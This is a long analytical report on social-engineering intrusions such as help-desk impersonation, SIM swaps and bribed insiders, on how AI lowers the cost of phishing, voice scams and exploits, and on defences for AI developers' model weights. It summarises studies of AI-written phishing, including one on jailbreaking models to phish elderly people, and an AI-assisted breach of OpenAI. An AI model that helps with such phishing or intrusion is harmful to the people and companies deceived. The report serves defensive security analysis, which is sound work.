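The formula also doesn't account for employees reporting an attacker who keeps calling the same company, which may make his later tries less likely to succeed than earlier ones. It leaves out the attacker's income too. US prosecutors allege that Scattered Spider members carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026). That is an average of about $960,000 per intrusion. If the allegation is right, even a tenfold rise in the price of a call would have left the group with a large profit.

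### What criminals have paid

Few real prices are on record, but those few are low. A security researcher told the Cyber Safety Review Board that workers in phone shops had carried out SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000 each. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week to phone-company employees, enough to pay for 20 to 40 swaps at that rate, but the Board doesn't report that anyone received the money.

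A SIM swap gives the attacker one person's calls and texts. If one swap in ten led to a useful company account, getting into a company would cost $5,000 to $10,000, about the same as in the invented example.

Stolen passwords are also cheap. The Board found that criminals could start an attack for a few thousand dollars with credentials stolen by malware, and that such attacks worked even against well-defended organisations. It cites the security firm Recorded Future's estimate that the number of these credentials for sale rose by 600% in a year.

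Specialists make attacks even easier, because an attacker doesn't have to learn every step himself. According to US prosecutors, the people behind a Telegram channel called Star Chat used false calls and texts to steal logins from phone-company employees, then sold SIM swaps as a service. A customer could get a victim's codes without speaking to a phone company. Mandiant has seen one group pass its access to another in less than 30 seconds.

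The attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, shows how attackers can fail and try again with little consequence. Owen Flowers, then 17, and Thalha Jubair, then 18, got in on August 31, 2024, using partial credentials from criminal marketplaces and then asking for a reset of the second factor. A National Crime Agency officer said they needed several attempts to get the reset, according to *'Selfish Bravado' Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026).

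The attackers probably lost a few minutes each time someone refused them. The attack cost Transport for London (TfL) £29 million in losses and recovery, and TfL estimates that it lost another £10 million in income. More than 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person.

### Who gains from a weak check

Some of the people who decide how carefully to check a caller don't suffer the consequences of a mistake. This may explain why weak checks are still used, though some parts of the argument have better evidence than others.

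#### Support staff and speed

Wes (2026), who writes for the security newsletter AlphaHunt, argues in *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker* that companies reward support staff for closing requests quickly, while any resulting break-in happens later and mostly harms someone else. Wes suggests making independent checks on callers fast and routine, and judging staff on how safely, as well as how quickly, they handle requests.

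This is plausible, but Wes gives no data. If he is right, help desks with strict speed targets should let in more impostors than those without, and a company with several help desks could test that. The Clorox transcripts, in which agents allegedly reset everything without asking a question, are consistent with his theory, but equally consistent with poor training or carelessness.

#### Outsourcing

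There is more evidence that outsourcing makes these attacks easier. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives outsourcing as an example of a cost saving that may not suit the threats a company faces. Many contractors' employees did not go through the same hiring and risk checks as the client's own staff. In a 2022 survey that the Board cites, only 34% of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them about a breach.

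Outsourcing gave the hacking group Scattered Spider more companies to attack and another kind of sender to impersonate. In November 2026, a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish member of the group, for his part in a campaign of false text messages to employees. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) lists outsourcing firms and IT suppliers among the victims and intended victims. Some of the texts to other companies' employees were made to look as if they came from such a supplier.

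Suppliers can also be slow to fix weak logins. Verizon followed suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured MFA, and only 23% fixed the problem completely. They fixed half of these MFA faults within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions.

A company is not necessarily safer if it runs its own help desk. An in-house agent can make the same mistake, and organisations are slow to patch their own software too. But a company can change its own procedures in a day, while changing a contractor's may require a new contract.

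#### Losses that fall on others

In the Buchanan case, the group broke into at least a dozen companies and used what it found there to steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. Prosecutors described the consequences for many of the victims as "severe, life-altering". The companies had costs too, but the stolen savings belonged to other people. SIM swaps have a similar problem, because the phone company controls the identity check, but its customer or the customer's employer suffers the theft.

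This argument is convincing for phone companies and contractors, but less so for MGM, Clorox and Marks and Spencer, which lost large sums of their own money and had strong reason to prevent the attacks.

A company in their position may have thought such a loss unlikely. Suppose it has 50,000 employees and could give each one two security keys at $25 apiece. That costs $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year if the keys last five years. Against a possible loss of $100 million, the keys pay for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of that loss by at least half a percentage point.

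Before 2023, an executive could have believed that the risk was smaller than that. This calculation leaves out the cost of replacing old systems that can't use security keys, which may be more than the price of the keys. It also leaves out smaller break-ins, and counting them would make the purchase look better.

#### Keys for some people

Many companies have bought keys or set up passkeys for only some employees, or still accept a weaker login alongside them. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the slow progress on the difficulty of using new login methods and fitting them into people's work. Victims often overcame these problems quickly after an attack. One organisation switched off texted codes everywhere. Others got rid of push approvals, moved to hardware keys or accepted logins only from computers they managed.

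A company that can make these repairs in the weeks after a break-in could probably have made many of them before, which suggests that low priority was often a bigger obstacle than technology. But people put up with disruption after an attack that they might have resisted a month earlier, so the speed of the repairs may make them look easier than they would have been before the attack.

A partial rollout also protects a company less than its coverage suggests. If 90% of employees must use a key, an attacker who can find out which 10% don't will call them, and his chance of success may hardly change. Extending the requirement to the last 10% could then reduce the risk more than imposing it on the first 90% did.

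### Did the attackers beat good defences?

One objection is that the famous victims made it easy by not having the right technology in place, so the callers' success doesn't prove that people are easier to defeat than technology. IT World Canada interpreted the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Lapsus$ as suggesting that many victims had only themselves to blame.

The Board said it didn't intend to blame anyone, but its evidence supports much of the objection, because organisations with hardware keys resisted the attacks best.

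Some members of the Board nevertheless thought the victims were well protected. Robert Joyce, who served on it, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023) that the attackers had got into some of the world's best-defended companies with cheap and familiar techniques. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can spend heavily on monitoring, specialists and security software and still let a help-desk agent replace an administrator's second factor after a short conversation. Marks and Spencer had tripled its security staff before it was attacked.

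The objection is therefore right about the remedy. Few of the victims had both phishing-resistant login and a strict recovery process, so these cases are poor evidence that deception beats the two combined. But they are good evidence of what an attacker could expect when he phoned a company, because most of the companies he could choose from had some weakness in their defenses.

The objection doesn't cover bribery or false applications approved on a genuine page, though, because a better login wouldn't have stopped either.

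### Arrests and prison sentences

Police have caught many of the people behind these attacks, and courts have begun to give them multi-year prison sentences. The table covers seven members of Scattered Spider.

| Person | Sentence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban | 10 years | US text-message campaign |
| Tyler Buchanan | 6 years | US text-message campaign |
| Owen Flowers | 5 years 6 months | Transport for London |
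| Thalha Jubair | 5 years 6 months | Transport for London |
| Ahmed Elbadawy | 3 years 9 months | US text-message campaign |
| Evans Osiebo | 3 years 9 months | US text-message campaign |
| Joel Evans | 2 years | US text-message campaign |

*British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) reports the US sentences. The first was Urban's, in August 2025, and the last was Buchanan's, on November 17, 2026. A London court sentenced Flowers and Jubair in July 2026, and Jubair is still wanted in the United States.

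Buchanan's sentence probably isn't a punishment for the ransomware attack on MGM, although Martin also lists that attack among the charges against him and the other four. The conspiracy Buchanan admitted in his plea agreement ended in April 2023, five months before the attack.

#### Young offenders

Several of these people had already dealt with the police, and it hadn't stopped them. Police sent Flowers a formal order to stop in October 2023 and offered him training on computer-crime law, which he declined. Poireault reports that he broke his bail conditions twice after his arrest over the TfL attack. Jubair had 22 previous convictions, the first for an offence he committed at 14. In 2023 a court had given him a youth rehabilitation order for offences connected with Lapsus$.

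Police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on British retailers, according to *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025). Krebs says Flowers and Jubair were among those arrested in that investigation. The July 2026 sentences don't cover those attacks.

The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) reports that Arion Kurtaj of Lapsus$ broke into Rockstar while on bail for earlier attacks. He was living in a hotel under police protection, and officers had taken his laptop. In December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital after an assessment found him determined to return to cybercrime. By July 2026 he was out of the hospital and due to face an ordinary criminal trial that November, according to TechSpot.

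The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the available punishments do little to deter juveniles. Some start hacking between the ages of 10 and 15, often through video game cheats, and meet older criminals on the same forums. Britain and the Netherlands run programmes that try to steer young hackers towards legal work, but the Board found no equivalent in the United States. Flowers's refusal shows that such an offer doesn't always work, though one case can't show how well a whole programme works.

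Some attackers want attention as well as money. The judge in the TfL case attributed the attack partly to "selfish bravado" and said the two defendants had streamed some of their progress to a live audience. A teenager who wants an audience may risk calls that a careful thief would avoid.

#### What prison does to the price

Suppose a caller counts six years in prison as a $600,000 loss and expects one in 100 successful break-ins to lead to that sentence. The risk of prison then adds $6,000 to the $10,000 that each successful break-in costs him. If he thinks he won't be caught, or doesn't think about it, the risk adds nothing.

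The delay makes the second attitude more likely. Buchanan's part in the conspiracy began in September 2021, and he was sentenced more than five years later. For someone who starts at 17, that is almost a third of his life so far.

The threat of prison can make crime less attractive overall, but it also applies to people who use exploits, so it gives an attacker no particular reason to stop calling help desks.

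Arrests seem to work better by removing people than by deterring others. Lapsus$ went quiet after arrests in 2022, which the FBI credited to the arrests. But the fraudulent calls continued, some allegedly made by people whose friends had been arrested. The group behind the BlackFile extortion hires its callers, so it can presumably replace any who go to prison.

Investigators are also short of people. In 2023 the FBI had about 22 cyber specialists posted abroad as assistant legal attachés, and the Justice Department had one prosecutor to coordinate international operations against cybercriminals. Victims often make the work harder by not reporting attacks, sometimes on their lawyers' advice.

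### How AI changes the price of a call

AI can reduce the effort each attempt takes by doing the research, writing the message or making the call. It could also raise the chance of success if its messages are more convincing than those a criminal would write.

Experiments suggest that it can do both, though most are small. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for at least one. Retired people and office workers may react very differently, so this is weak evidence about companies.

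An earlier experiment is more useful because it compared AI with people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails that human experts had written for each recipient, also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had then improved.

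With about 25 people in each group, there could be a real difference between the AI and the experts despite their equal scores. The gap between 12% and 54% is much too large to be chance. Tailoring an email to its reader clearly helped, and using AI made this possible without paying an expert for each email.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an automated phone caller and tested it on 240 people playing employees of an invented company. About half gave the caller sensitive information, including some the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. The participants were playing a part and had nothing to lose, so the rate in a real company would probably be lower.

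The success rate could be much lower and still suit an attacker. Suppose an automated call costs $5 instead of $500 and succeeds one time in 200 instead of one in 20. Each successful entry then costs $1,000 on average instead of $10,000. But it also takes an average of 200 calls, and if they all went to one company, somebody would very likely report them before one succeeded. The attacker could instead spread the calls over many companies, as long as he didn't mind which one he got into.

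#### Cloned voices and faces

Criminals have already used AI to imitate particular people. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in 2024 that it was the victim of a fraud in Hong Kong. An employee joined a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and made transfers worth about $25 million.

The Arup case was a payment fraud rather than a case of initial access, because nobody had to break into the company's systems. But it shows that a live imitation can convince someone who has reason to know the faces. That matters for a help desk that relies on a manager's approval or a video check, though the callers in the best-known break-ins didn't need tools for this kind of imitation.

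#### What investigators have seen

Mandiant found that most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from human mistakes and failures in companies' systems. It also found that attackers were using language models more, especially early in an attack and to build rapport with a victim, but it doesn't think AI directly caused the year's breaches.

Verizon has similar evidence from breaches up to November 2025. The median attacker it studied had researched or used AI help with 15 known techniques. When attackers used AI to develop malware, less than 2.5% of cases involved a technique with few or no earlier examples. Attackers were mostly using familiar techniques, presumably faster or with less skill.

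These findings are consistent with the experiments, because an investigator would see an ordinary phone call even if the caller had used AI to research the employee in five minutes instead of an hour. Mandiant's judgement is good evidence that AI hadn't created a new kind of break-in by 2025, but it doesn't show how many ordinary break-ins AI had made easier.

### How AI changes the price of an exploit

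AI may be reducing the effort needed to develop exploits faster than the effort needed to make scam calls. Verizon says early signs from 2026 suggest AI is playing a growing role in finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

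According to VulnCheck, attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has hardly changed. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. So even with a steady percentage, companies face about twice as many exploited flaws.

In the invented example, a new exploit that works 80% of the time costs $500,000. For it to cost less per entry than phone calls, its price would have to fall by more than 98%, to under $8,000, if the attacker could use it on only one company. If the attacker could use it on ten, the price would have to fall by more than 84%, to under $80,000. If automation cut the cost of an entry by phone to $1,000, those limits would drop to $800 and $8,000.

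Nobody has published reliable late-2026 prices for either, so it's unclear which is now cheaper. The answer also depends on how fast companies install fixes. AI helps defenders find flaws before criminals do, but attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Even before most of the 2026 increase, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier and was taking longer to fix them.

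Cheaper exploits don't seem to have stopped the phone calls so far. Google and Reuters found callers posing as IT staff targeting more than 200 companies over five weeks in the summer of 2026, when the number of recorded security flaws was already rising quickly. Phone calls don't become more expensive when the price of exploits falls, and a gang that can afford both methods can use both.

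## What this means for fast-growing AI developers

Companies that train large AI models have employees, help desks and login pages, so the methods in the earlier cases could work on them too. They also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The developer has no way to disable a stolen copy as it would a stolen password.

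### Attempts on developers so far

The known attempts on AI developers look much like attempts on other companies, and none described here led to a confirmed theft of model weights.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to a New York Times report carried in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Whether or not the break-in started with deception, the research secrets were kept in a chat program, the kind of application that an ordinary employee's login opens.

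In May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group used email to try to install malware on the devices of fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation (Axios, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, 2024). That October, OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent ties to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer-support emails to its staff (Fiegerman, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, 2024). Telling support staff to distrust strangers isn't much use, because they have to open messages from strangers, just as help-desk agents have to take calls from them.

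Attackers have also gone through a supplier. In November 2025 Mixpanel, which measured how people used one of OpenAI's websites, detected a text-message phishing campaign. The attackers copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some programmers who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the data included no chats, passwords or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel. As at Coinbase, the stolen data is probably useful mainly for making the next false message more convincing.

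#### Borrowing a developer's name

Sometimes the attackers want only to use the developer's reputation. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a China-aligned group, which it calls TA419, impersonating economists and AI experts. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the group impersonated a senior Anthropic employee to write to a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy. From July it posed as a former White House science official, among others.

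The first messages were harmless invitations, such as one to join a made-up advisory committee. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a fake Microsoft login page that relayed their login to Microsoft in real time. The page also ticked the "Keep me signed in" box for them so the stolen session would last longer.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the campaign, at a handful of organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). The campaign didn't touch Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic couldn't have stopped it by protecting its own logins. The recipients could have protected themselves with passkeys, which Proofpoint recommends, or by contacting the supposed sender some other way.

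#### A break-in through software flaws

The deepest recent break-in at an AI developer used software flaws. On July 25, 2026, researchers at Hacktron combined a flaw in a forum with one in OpenAI's single sign-on to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Hacktron, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that the researchers reached internal systems in less than 72 hours with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.

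Researchers at Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code repository and then reported the flaws to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India.

A flaw in single sign-on can do an AI developer as much damage as a help-desk agent deceived over the phone. If an attacker can use the flaw to go around the login, security keys may not help, and the developer could lose its code even if every employee has a key and the help desk makes no mistakes.

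### Applicants under false names

An applicant hired under a false identity doesn't have to talk anyone into sharing a login, because the company gives him one. When Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026, it told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

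Companies list many remote dangers in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, which has roughly 300 pages. Most risk warnings concern what might happen, but the one about false applicants reports something that has happened. Investors can sue over false statements of fact in a prospectus, so the claim deserves more trust than a press release. The quoted passage doesn't include the number of false applicants or whether any of them got a job.

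The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's insider cases are the best-known false applicants. Most of them probably want the salary, but they still have real employee accounts, and whoever directs them can tell them to use that access for other purposes.

Remote interviews don't reliably catch impostors. KnowBe4, a security-training vendor, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after checking his background and references and interviewing him four times by video. The background check found nothing wrong because he was using a real American's stolen identity, and his face matched the photograph in his application because somebody had altered it with AI. KnowBe4 noticed him only when his new work computer began loading malware. It said that he hadn't gained access to its systems.

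That case is embarrassing for a company that teaches others to spot deception, but the mistake was easy to make. The company compared the applicant's face with a picture he had supplied.

Remote hiring also separates steps that one person used to complete in the same building. One person can lend identity documents, another can sit the interview, and a third can receive the laptop. In several American prosecutions, helpers kept company laptops in their homes so that workers abroad would appear to be in the United States.

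The simplest remedy is to make every new employee collect their laptop and security key in person. Whoever hands them over can compare the employee's face with the identity document and a recording of the interview. If half of 5,000 new employees had to travel at $1,500 each, the total would be $3.75 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. An impostor could still use a good forged document, but the same person would have to do the interview and collect the equipment, which is harder for someone based in North Korea.

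Even good checks let some false applicants through when a developer receives many applications. Suppose a developer has 5,000 job openings a year and receives 100 applications for each, and one applicant in 500 is using a false identity. That makes 1,000 false applicants a year, and checks that stop 99.5% of them would still let five in.

#### A real employee with other loyalties

Identity checks don't help against someone who applies under his own name. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. According to the complaint, cameras had recorded him near the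 room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there.

A Saudi royal had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, and the two were in regular contact, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Alfozan also allegedly used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has ruled on these allegations.

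If the claims are true, OpenAI found the recorder quickly, about two days after he installed it. But he had worked there for more than a year by then, so extra supervision of employees in their first months wouldn't have covered him. Anthropic's filing also warns that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

### What fast hiring adds

Large AI developers have added staff quickly, but their revenue has grown faster. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in one year, to 4.7 times its earlier level, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). With that increase, a company whose total revenue grew tenfold over the same period would have roughly doubled its staff.

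Suppose a developer doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 employees in a year. Over about 250 working days, it would enrol an average of at least 20 people a day. If it also has to replace 750 people who leave, it makes 5,750 hires, or 23 a day.

When a company doubles its headcount in a year, at least half its staff at the end of that year have worked there for less than a year. If two employees chosen at random speak to each other, the chance that both have been there longer than a year is at most one in four. In a company that grows by 10% and loses nobody, the chance is about 83%.

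| After one year | Grows by 10% | Doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with under a year's service | 9% | 50% |
| Pairs of colleagues with at least one newcomer | 17% | 75% |

People catch many impostors because they know their colleagues. In a company that has quickly doubled in size, it is normal to hear an unfamiliar voice from IT or to see an unfamiliar name asking for access to a document. The manager who has to approve a reset may have met the employee only twice, so asking her to recognise the employee's voice or recall a shared conversation is a much weaker check.

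#### How much easier newcomers make it

New employees at the European holding company in the training studies were at least three times as likely as others to fall for a simulated phishing email. At a developer where half the staff joined in the past year, a threefold risk that lasted only for an employee's first month would affect about 4% of the staff at any time and make an email's average success rate about 8% higher than it would be with no newcomers. If the extra risk lasted a whole year, it would affect half the staff and double the average success rate.

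The first number is probably closer to the truth, because employees learn what a normal request looks like well before they have been there a year. Either number understates the problem if attackers choose their targets. People announce new jobs online, so an attacker can find new employees and call only them. With 20 people starting every day, there is always someone in their first week to call.

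#### The first login

A new employee's first enrolment resembles account recovery because she has no existing login to prove who she is. If the company sends a temporary password to her personal email, anyone who controls that mailbox can set up her account before she does and register their own phone.

The volume of enrolments also makes it easier for an attacker to pose as a new employee. At 20 enrolments a day, the help desk will regularly hear from people who can't get their phone or key to work on their first morning. These callers won't know their employee number or the name of their manager's manager, and a sensible agent will forgive them. An attacker can therefore blame wrong answers on being new.

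One advantage of fast growth is that a company can give new employees a stronger login from the start, which is easier than changing the habits of people who have worked there for years. If the developer gives each new employee two security keys in person and never sets up a weaker login for them, half its staff will have the stronger method within a year, though it would still have to switch the other half. The developer probably also has fewer old systems that can't use keys than a retailer like Marks and Spencer.

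### From one employee's account to the weights

Suppose an attacker has taken over the account of Anna, who works in recruitment at an AI developer. He can probably read her email and chat messages, search internal documents and open personnel files. Several controls should still prevent him from copying a model's weights.

#### Access limits

Only the few people and programs that need the weights should have access to the storage that holds them. Anna isn't one of them, so the attacker has to find someone who is, or find a password that somebody left exposed, as the attacker at Uber did. Her account helps him do both, because it may contain an organisation chart and a chat history, and it lets him write to an engineer as a colleague.

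Internal AI tools can speed up this search. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search that much material. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

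Hacktron's researchers reached a code repository, and OpenAI's statement suggests that they would still have had some way to go before reaching a model.

If a developer's model weight storage uses the same single sign-on as its payroll site, a caller who gets the help desk to reset the right engineer's account can reach the weights. The developer can prevent this by protecting the storage with a separate key that the ordinary help desk cannot replace.

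#### Approval by two people

An engineer who needs the weights can request temporary access, which a second person must approve. An attacker who has taken over the engineer's account then has to get past that second person too.

How much protection a second approver adds depends on who picks that person. Suppose 20 colleagues can approve requests, and each has a 5% chance of approving a bad one. If an attacker can ask them one after another without anyone connecting the requests, he has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting an approval. If the system picks one approver and freezes the request after a refusal, his chance is 5%.

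Fast growth makes the 5% harder to achieve, because an approver who joined recently may not know the engineer and her project well enough to notice that the request makes no sense.

The rule also has to cover the people who run the controls. An administrator who can add approvers or give himself access can get around the rule without persuading anyone else, and so can a caller who takes over his account.

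#### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, and a developer can use that. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the network restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold it, the theft takes time:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
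| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic the system needs for its normal work. A research cluster may need to send little data out, but the computers that answer customers' questions send text all day. A thief could also compress the weights or store each parameter less precisely, which might halve the transfer time with some loss of quality.

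Attackers can easily copy out secrets that are smaller than model weights. The Microsoft source code that Lapsus$ published, about 37 gigabytes, would take a little over eight hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. A researcher's explanation of a new training method could fit in a single message. Controls that depend on the size of the weights therefore do not protect the kind of information that the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023, which might help a competitor build its own model.

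#### Monitoring

A slow transfer helps the developer only if somebody notices it before it finishes. At 10 megabits per second, a thief discovered after two days, as the intruders at Marks and Spencer were, would have about a fifth of a model's one terabyte of weights, which is probably not much use by itself.

The Coinbase case is less reassuring, because the bribed support agents copied data they were allowed to see. An engineer who legitimately copies model weights every week could hide a theft among those copies, and a second approver might approve the request because it looked routine.

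### What developers say they do

Developers have described some of these defences publicly. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it calls the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to make its model weights harder to steal. It applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required it. Its announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on the rate of outgoing data.

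According to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, OpenAI has installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and keeps some systems isolated. In August 2026, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, a source told Reuters.

Constantin summarises a Financial Times investigation of November 2026 into how technology companies protect themselves from spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

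Some of these measures would do little against the attacks in the earlier cases. Turnstiles, for example, would not have stopped the attackers who got into Twitter and Clorox by phone. Vetting, which guards against false applicants, is more relevant, as are isolated systems, which guard against anyone who has stolen an ordinary login.

#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has a retired general on its board, but not how many engineers can request access to its weights, how often a second approver refuses, or whether the limit on outgoing data works when someone tests it. Most of the Financial Times' details come from anonymous sources, and the companies' statements are short and general.

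Former employees give a different but partial view. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Both accounts could be right about different years, since the complaints go back to 2022 and the engineers moved in August 2026.

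Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent misuse by someone who has access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a path to some of its models had stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, ran on that path for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

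A written policy at least gives critics something specific to challenge. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that lists the attackers its ASL-3 defences should stop, including criminal hacker groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary insiders. The policy leaves out insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

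The critic argues that "corporate espionage teams" has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That promise would be hard to keep, because large cloud companies run data centres for AI developers, and some of their staff can physically reach the machines. People in the discussion that followed disagreed about how many of those staff the policy should count, and nobody outside the companies can settle the number.

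The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters more for the attacks in this report. An attack in which a criminal group deceives an engineer who can request access to the weights is in scope, because the attackers are outsiders. But if the group pays her $20,000 to help, she is a sophisticated insider, and the policy doesn't cover the attack. Lapsus$ used both deception and bribery, and a group that fails with one can try the other.

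A developer could make its security claims easier to judge without giving attackers much help. It could publish the approximate number of people who can request the weights, or it could hire outside testers, give them an ordinary employee's account, and report how far they got. It should also let the testers call the help desk.

### Do the Lapsus$ break-ins refute RAND's security levels?

The best-known way to grade these defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attacker each should probably stop, and gives a rough idea of the people, time and money behind each kind of attack.

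| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
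| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Lapsus$ seems hard to place in this table because it was a small group that included teenagers, yet it got into companies that spend far more on security than the whole group could have earned. The break-in at Uber fits the first or second row, since it apparently took little more than a password and repeated login prompts.

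One answer is that the grading is wrong because it ranks attackers with more resources as more dangerous. Money can buy exploits and computers, but not necessarily someone who sounds like a colleague. A government with 100 skilled hackers may have nobody who can talk to a help desk in Ohio as convincingly as a 19-year-old from Florida. If deception works as well for the attacker in the second row as for the one in the fourth, a company can't assume that defences against expensive attacks will also stop cheap ones.

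The other answer is that the victims were at a low level, however much they spent, because the levels describe what a company's defences can stop. Defences like Uber's, with one-press login approvals and an administrator's credentials on a shared drive, don't reach level 2, even if the company also has an expensive monitoring system.

The second answer is better, but if every break-in proves that the victim's level was lower than people thought, no break-in could ever count against the grading. RAND's report partly avoids this problem because it also lists the measures a company needs at each level, so the grading can be tested. If a company had all the measures for level 3 and still lost its weights to a small group of callers, that would be evidence against the grading.

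The Lapsus$ cases don't contradict RAND's security levels. Those levels apply to the systems around a model's weights, whereas the thefts involved source code and company data from networks that nobody had set up to protect weights. A developer could be at level 3 in the systems around its weights and at level 1 in its email. The cases do show that the common shortcut of judging a company's level by its budget or fame is unreliable.

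A company that uses the table to prepare only for attackers with small budgets could still face an insider. Lapsus$ advertised for insiders, and an outsider who recruits one with a bribe moves up to the third row.

AI also makes the sizes in the table less reliable, because attackers can do more in a few days with a capable model than they could in 2024. A developer that met the standard for level 3 then would have to test its defences again to know whether it still does. Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours, about the time that RAND allows an amateur. They were skilled professionals and didn't reach any weights, so the case doesn't put OpenAI's weight storage at level 1.
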